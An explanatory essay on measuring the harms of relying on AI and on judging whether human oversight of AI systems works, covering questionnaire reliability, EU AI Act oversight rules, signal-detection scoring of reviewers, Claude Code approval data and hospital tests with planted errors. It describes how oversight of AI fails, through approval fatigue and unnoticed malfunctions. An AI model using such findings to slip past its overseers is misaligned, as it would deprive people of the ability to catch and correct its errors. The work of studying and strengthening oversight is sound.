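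If everyone responds to the experiment in much the same way, the variance between people is small, and so is the reliability. For *The reliability paradox*, Hedge and colleagues gave students seven classic laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. In a large replication project, every laboratory that tried to reproduce the Stroop effect succeeded. Yet the retest reliabilities for the seven tasks ranged from 0 to .82, and most were low, mainly because people differed so little.

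Tests of over-reliance could easily have the same problem. Suppose radiologists see 20 planted errors each and accept 55% on average. If their true acceptance rates differ with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the test has a reliability of about .79. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the reliability drops to about .17, and raising it to .80 would take nearly 400 planted errors per person. With only 20, the test would still show convincingly that radiologists accept errors, but it would be almost useless for identifying which radiologists accept the most.

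A test that ranks people badly can still track changes in one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly took a test of how well they could hold back a response. Their overall scores did not predict who snacked more, but momentary changes in a person's score predicted her own snacking in the next hour. Similarly, planted errors might show that a radiologist checks less at the end of a shift than at the start, even if they can't show that she checks less than her colleagues.

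Noise explains only part of the disagreement, because some behavioural tests are very reliable and still disagree with questionnaires. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which people with manipulative or callous personalities reported little empathy but did as well as anyone on a highly reliable test of it. They were able to empathise but usually didn't. Similarly, a radiologist who knows she is being tested may catch every planted error, then truthfully report in a questionnaire that she seldom checks for errors on an ordinary day. Both results would be accurate, so correcting for noise should not make them agree.

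A questionnaire can also be consistent but misleading. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* used a scale with a reliability of .86 to ask people how well they keep track of their own thinking. But those who rated themselves higher were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test. Correcting for unreliability would make this negative correlation more negative.

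Correcting for unreliability doesn't help with discriminant validity either. If the Florida questionnaires had reliabilities of .80 and the over-reliance test .60, the test's correlation with self-assessed over-reliance would rise from .355 to .51, and its correlation with trust from .441 to .64. Trust would still correlate with the test at least as strongly as self-assessed over-reliance does.

Noise can also make related harms look separate. Dang and colleagues note that behavioural tasks correlate weakly even with other tasks that should be related to them. If over-reliance and lost skill truly correlated at .60, and each test had a reliability of .40, the observed correlation would be only .24. A researcher could take that as evidence of two separate harms, when the correlation was low mostly because the tests were short and unreliable.

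### The matrix with real figures

The table below is the trait-by-method matrix from the radiologists' example, with real correlations in place of the invented ones. Higher scores mean more harm. The bold figure is a direct measurement, and the figures in italics are the nearest available substitutes.

| | Questionnaire: over-reliance | Questionnaire: lost skill | Questionnaire: lost agency | Test: over-reliance | Test: lost skill | Test: lost agency |
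|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: over-reliance | – | | | | | |
| Questionnaire: lost skill | *.6* | – | | | | |
| Questionnaire: lost agency | *.6* | *.6* | – | | | |
| Test: over-reliance | **.36** | empty | empty | – | | |
| Test: lost skill | empty | empty | empty | *.15* | – | |
| Test: lost agency | empty | empty | *about 0* | empty | empty | – |

Nine of the 15 cells are empty, and only one contains a correlation between measures of the right constructs, from a study of 50 students. The three figures of .6 are implied correlations between single items on the AI Dependence Scale. The .15 is the offloading result with its sign reversed. It relates delegation to knowledge of one's own new program, whereas the cell is meant to relate accepted errors to a skill that someone used to have. The "about 0" is based on the repeated finding that intentional binding does not correlate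 with people's reports of how much control they feel, and binding may have little to do with agency.

These figures can't establish a single factor across methods, but they show how to test for one. If one factor produced every score, correlations of .6 among the questionnaires would mean that each loads on it at about .77, and the correlation of .36 would mean that the over-reliance test loads at about .46. The over-reliance test should then also correlate at about .36 with the questionnaires on lost skill and lost agency. If the harms are separate, those two correlations should be clearly lower. The Florida researchers could have measured both by adding a page of questions after the programming problems, although they would have needed more than 50 students to tell .36 from .20.

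So far, the only general factor with any support is among questionnaire answers, and it may reflect people's opinion of AI rather than a harm. Trust predicted accepted errors as well as self-assessed over-reliance did, which we would expect if people answered both sets of questions from the same overall impression of the chatbot.

The strongest evidence that two of these measures are distinct is for trust and reliance. Their correlations range from very weak to about .4, and AI literacy was related to them in opposite directions. Over-reliance and under-reliance also seem distinct, since programming knowledge was associated with one and trust in the chatbot with the other, but that result needs a larger sample. The evidence for separating delegation from lost skill comes from experiments rather than correlations. Students whose chatbot gave hints largely avoided the harm that other students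 suffered, and customer support agents kept much of their gain during outages of their AI assistant.

No study described here has compared accepted errors with a measured loss of skill in the same people. None has compared either with a behavioural measure of agency, partly because nobody has a good one. The studies that planted errors did not report whether heavier users accepted more of them, so amount of use, the most obvious confound, has not been tested against behaviour either.

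## Judging whether human oversight is preserved

A hospital that relies on a radiologist to catch an AI system's errors needs to know whether she can recognise an error, is looking for errors, would contradict the system, and has the time and authority to stop a wrong result from going out. Most available measures relate to only one of these requirements, and some relate to none.

### What an overseer needs

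*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four similar conditions. An effective overseer has causal power (she can change what the system does or the consequences), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Her skill, her attention and the information she receives all contribute to epistemic access. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats that information as a separate precondition, since even an expert can't catch an error if the software hides the evidence for it.

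A person overseeing an AI system may have authority over it only on paper. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. They also point out that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through if she doubts she could justify rejecting it. A test of the overseer's judgement would not reveal either problem.

The table shows which requirement each kind of measure informs.

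| Measure | Requirement it informs | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test without the AI | Skill | Whether she looks for errors when the AI is on |
| Record of the information she opens | Attention | Whether she takes in what she opens |
| Share of right first answers she keeps after wrong advice | Willingness to disagree | Whether she forms a first answer in ordinary work |
| Share of wrong outputs she rejects | Skill, attention and willingness together | Whether the hospital acts on her rejections |
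| Trust questionnaire | Willingness, indirectly | What she does when the AI is wrong |
| AI dependence questionnaire | Mainly how she might cope if the AI failed | Whether she catches errors while it works |
| Sense of Agency Scale | None directly | Whether she defers to the AI |
| Ratings of disempowerment potential | Willingness, in personal decisions | Whether she accepts faulty work |
| Workload and override records | Time and authority | Whether she would use them |
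| Hours of use | None | All four |

A person's ability to oversee an AI depends more on their current skill than on whether that skill has declined. A trainee who never learned to read scans without AI and an expert who has forgotten how will miss the same tumours.

A combined "agency" score would not show which requirement had failed. Suppose that stopping an error takes four steps: the radiologist looks, recognises the error, decides to contradict the system and gets the report stopped in time. One radiologist succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first three steps but only 30% of the time at the last, because the software sends reports out after two minutes. Another succeeds 79% of the time at every step. Both average 79%, but the first stops about 26% of errors (.95 × .95 × .95 × .30) and the second about 39%. If the first radiologist recognised every error she looked at, she would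 still stop only 27%. If the hospital instead held reports long enough for her to succeed 95% of the time at the last step, she would stop 81%.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a work test they are developing for people who use AI. Candidates must pass every area rather than reach an average score, so speed can't make up for unreliable work. The same rule suits oversight, because an overseer who notices problems but can't act on them is no safeguard.

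### What EU law demands

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in medicine, hiring and education. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

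- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using the systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but Sterz and colleagues find little in them about intentions. They also think the clause on automation bias is out of place among the technical ones, because it singles out one of many psychological problems.

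That clause is also weaker than it seems, because an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. In Skitka's study, training about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training in AI.

The obligations do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates. A radiology system sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

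Organisations therefore have time to decide how they will show that their oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to over-trust AI, and whether a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while testers recorded whether they detected its errors, intervened and overrode it correctly. Checklists are cheap, but a hospital could satisfy one with a slide presentation. Tests cost far more and may not carry over from one setting to another, so Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using them where a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems too generous to checklists, because a hospital could clearly satisfy every item while its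 radiologists missed most of the system's errors.

### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the more basic argument that oversight rules assume abilities people lack. As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they limit fully automated decisions and stress human discretion. But there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their own judgement with a system's to reach better decisions than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and training or confidence scores help only inconsistently. Requiring oversight may therefore do little except make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

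Critics also find it ironic that developers often build an AI system because they expect it to outperform human experts, and organisations then appoint those same experts to correct it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators spotted automated errors in some studies, and better design can help. In one method, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the system acts alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people choose more accurately this way. Sterz and colleagues conclude that oversight shouldn't be dismissed before spelling out when it can work. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks oversight is impossible, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, since a hospital can't infer from successes elsewhere that its own radiologists meet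 the conditions for effective oversight.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, offer a way to get that evidence. They treat oversight as signal detection, in which a person tries to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and discuss how the task, the system and the person could each affect success. The approach also extends to unfair outputs if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. On this view, researchers can measure how well particular people oversee a particular system, but there is no general answer to whether people can oversee AI.

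A recent experiment of this kind gave discouraging results. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's recommendations. They told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail more and more:

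| Block of ten recordings | AI correct | Physicians with AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 60% | Above the AI, below physicians alone |
| Third | 50% | Above the AI, below physicians alone |
| Fourth | 0% | 58% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the physicians did little better than chance in the last block. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The figures for physicians alone come from those unaided answers, which did not get significantly worse over the experiment. Answering first did not protect this group, which scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

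Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed any. So physicians could override some wrong answers without realising that the system was failing. Average trust fell by only about 0.4 standard deviations while the system went from 90% accurate to always wrong. Physicians in the group that answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before. A hospital that monitored trust and confidence would have learned very little about the malfunction.

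The decline was faster than most real ones, and in the last block the picture of each heart sound also didn't match the audio, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the AI's wrong answers. But the experiment supports Green's demand for evidence, and it shows how much a judgment about oversight depends on the definition of success. Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria: people with AI should outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than people alone. In the last three blocks, the physicians met the first criterion and failed the second. The first is easy to meet when the AI is bad enough, since random guessing would beat an AI that is always wrong.

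### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. Two reviewers each reject 50 and approve 950. The first catches 40 of the faulty outputs and rejects 10 sound ones. The second rejects at random and so catches an average of 2.5 faulty outputs.

Signal detection theory describes each reviewer with two numbers. The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty outputs rejected, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of sound outputs rejected. Then:

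d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and is zero when the reviewer cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, measures how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before rejecting an output, and is positive when the reviewer leans towards approving.

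| | First reviewer | Second reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected, of 50 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 950 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Correct decisions | 98% | 90.5% |
| d′ | 3.15 | 0 |
| c | 0.73 | 1.64 |

The approval rate doesn't distinguish an excellent overseer from a useless one. Overall accuracy does better here, but it can also mislead. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right 95% of the time and score higher than the second reviewer. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same sensitivity, and differ only in how readily they say yes.

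A high d′ doesn't guarantee good oversight either, because the reviewer may set the wrong threshold. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best one. If we count only the costs of mistakes, it becomes:

best threshold = (sound outputs / faulty outputs) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed fault)

The threshold for rejecting an output is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence must be if the output is faulty than if it is sound. A reviewer's actual threshold is e raised to the power d′ × c, which is about 10 for the first reviewer. With 19 sound outputs for every faulty one, a threshold of 10 would be ideal if missing a fault were only about twice as bad as a needless rejection. Missing a tumour is surely worse than that. If it were 19 times as bad, the ideal threshold would be 1. With the same ability, she would then catch about 47 faults instead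 of 40 and needlessly reject about 55 sound outputs instead of 10.

Peh and colleagues define over-reliance as setting too lenient a threshold for accepting AI outputs, given the stakes. The first reviewer could be over-relying by this definition despite her excellent d′, and would then need to reject outputs more readily. The second reviewer needs to learn to recognise faults, or to start reading the outputs, because rejecting more of them at random would only create work.

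The way software presents an AI's output can change the threshold without affecting accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people assess hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but people given recommendations required less evidence, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that AI had extracted. The design of the information they received also changed how well they detected errors. A reviewer's d′ and c therefore describe her work with a particular system and screen, so a hospital should measure them again when it changes either.

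### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Anthropic has published data on how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each action or turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

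Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* gives a favourable interpretation, in which experienced users stop checking each step but intervene when something looks wrong. That would be sensible supervision, and it may well be what happened. But several other explanations fit the same figures:

- A new user who approves each action can stop a bad one by declining it. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people stopped no more bad actions than before.
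- Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often.
- Their turns may be longer. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30, the interruption rates are 0.5 and 0.3 per 100 actions, so the experienced user interrupts less for the amount of work done.
- People who supervised badly and had a bad experience may have given up long before their 750th session.

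*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the shift away from it may come from people changing a setting once they know the product. It also reports that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, because they were paying less attention, or both.

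Approval records are just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of an AI agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but 93% would also be the right approval rate if 7% of requests were bad and users declined exactly those. Judging the supervision requires knowing which actions were faulty and how many of them users stopped.

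### Testing with planted errors

An organisation can test human oversight by planting faults whose number and location it knows. A hospital might alter a small share of its AI system's results, mix them with unaltered ones in the normal queue, and record which results each radiologist rejects. The hospital would have to correct every altered result before it reached another doctor or the patient.

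Altering results after the AI has produced them is also more practical. When Peh and colleagues instructed a current model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use code to insert errors of types common in AI-written summaries, such as unsupported additions and missing content. They also include surprising but true statements, because otherwise a candidate could score well by rejecting anything that looked odd. A hospital using this method would therefore need to score false alarms as well as correctly detected errors.

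Small samples make hit rates very imprecise. If a radiologist catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Even someone who catches all 20 could have a true rate as low as 83%. Estimating one person's rate to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 planted errors. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, she would have to review 5,000 outputs. Twelve radiologists with 20 planted errors each would give a similarly precise estimate for the team, or a slightly less precise one if their hit rates differ much.

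The hospital could save time by making half the test cases faulty, but the results would then overstate the share of faults its radiologists usually catch, because it makes sense to reject more cases when faults are common. If the first reviewer adjusted her threshold to suit a test with 50% faults, but had the same ability and weighed missed faults against wrong rejections as before, she would catch about 96% of the faults instead of her usual 80%.

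If a reviewer rejects none of the faulty outputs, or all of them, z becomes infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty outputs, then adds one half to the number of false alarms and one to the number of sound outputs. This correction can mislead when there are few faulty outputs and many sound ones. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs in the example would get a d′ of about 0.9, even though she had not distinguished faulty outputs from sound ones. The hospital should therefore report the raw counts next to d′.

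Radiologists may also check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Testing in secret avoids this but may damage staff's trust in the hospital. A reasonable compromise is to tell radiologists that planted errors will appear throughout the year without saying when. This may make them more vigilant, which is welcome, but the hospital can then expect the measured hit rate to hold only while the programme continues.

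A reviewer might use a second AI to find the errors. In Peh and colleagues' trials, a current model with access to the source material corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs. If reviewers would also use a second AI at work, the score is a fair measure of how well the reviewer and AI find errors together, but it isn't evidence of the reviewer's own skill.

Test designers can plant only errors they have thought of, and this limit is the hardest to overcome. A radiologist who catches every planted case of the AI overlooking a tumour may still miss a kind of failure that nobody at the hospital has seen before.

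### A minimum set of measurements

For an AI system whose errors could seriously harm someone, a hospital or other deployer would need at least the following:

| Measurement | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test without AI, before deployment and at intervals | Overseers have enough skill, and whether it has fallen | Whether they use the skill when the AI is on |
| Planted errors among sound outputs in the normal queue | The team catches known kinds of error at a known rate | Why someone missed an error |
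| First answers before the AI's output, on a sample of cases | People keep right answers when the AI is wrong | What they do when the AI's output comes first |
| Record of evidence opened and time spent | People had the chance to notice an error | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Follow-up of every rejection | Rejections change the outcome in time | How many faults people never rejected |
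| Independent check of a random sample of approvals | How many real faults get through | Faults that the checker misses too |
| Short, confidential questions after a shift | Reasons for not checking or not objecting | How many errors people missed |

Following up rejections takes little work and is informative. Of the first reviewer's 50 rejections, 40 were right, while the second reviewer would have only two or three right. But someone who rejected only the five most obvious faults would have a perfect record on this check and still miss 45. The random sample of approvals would reveal these missed faults. In 200 approvals, an independent checker should find about two faults from the first reviewer, about 10 from the second, and about nine from the third.

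Questionnaires have a smaller role. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, by Fischer and Schraffenberger, proposes a self-report scale that could serve as a proxy for over-reliance and effective oversight. Some items ask whether the system helped the user evaluate its recommendation. The scale has not yet been validated, and the physicians with the failing AI show how little people may notice. Answers about circumstances are easier to trust. For example, a radiologist can say that she stopped objecting because her supervisor complained about delays, a reason that planted errors would not reveal.

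Some failures are too gradual for any individual to see. If a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a doctor who sees 10 outputs a week can expect one error a week instead of one every two weeks, and would struggle to notice. A hospital that checks 1,000 outputs can expect 100 errors instead of 50. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which other staff look for patterns across many cases. A hospital needs both, and good results for its radiologists are not evidence that anyone is doing systemic oversight.

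The deployer should set a minimum for each requirement in advance, based on how much harm a missed error would do, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. If the radiologists fall short on skill, they need practice without the system. If they can recognise errors but don't look for them, a lighter workload or a different screen may help more than training. If their rejections change nothing, management has to change the procedure. If no remedy brings the hit rate up to the minimum, the hospital should stop counting its radiologists as a safeguard against the system's errors, and restrict the system to cases where it can tolerate those errors or stop using it.
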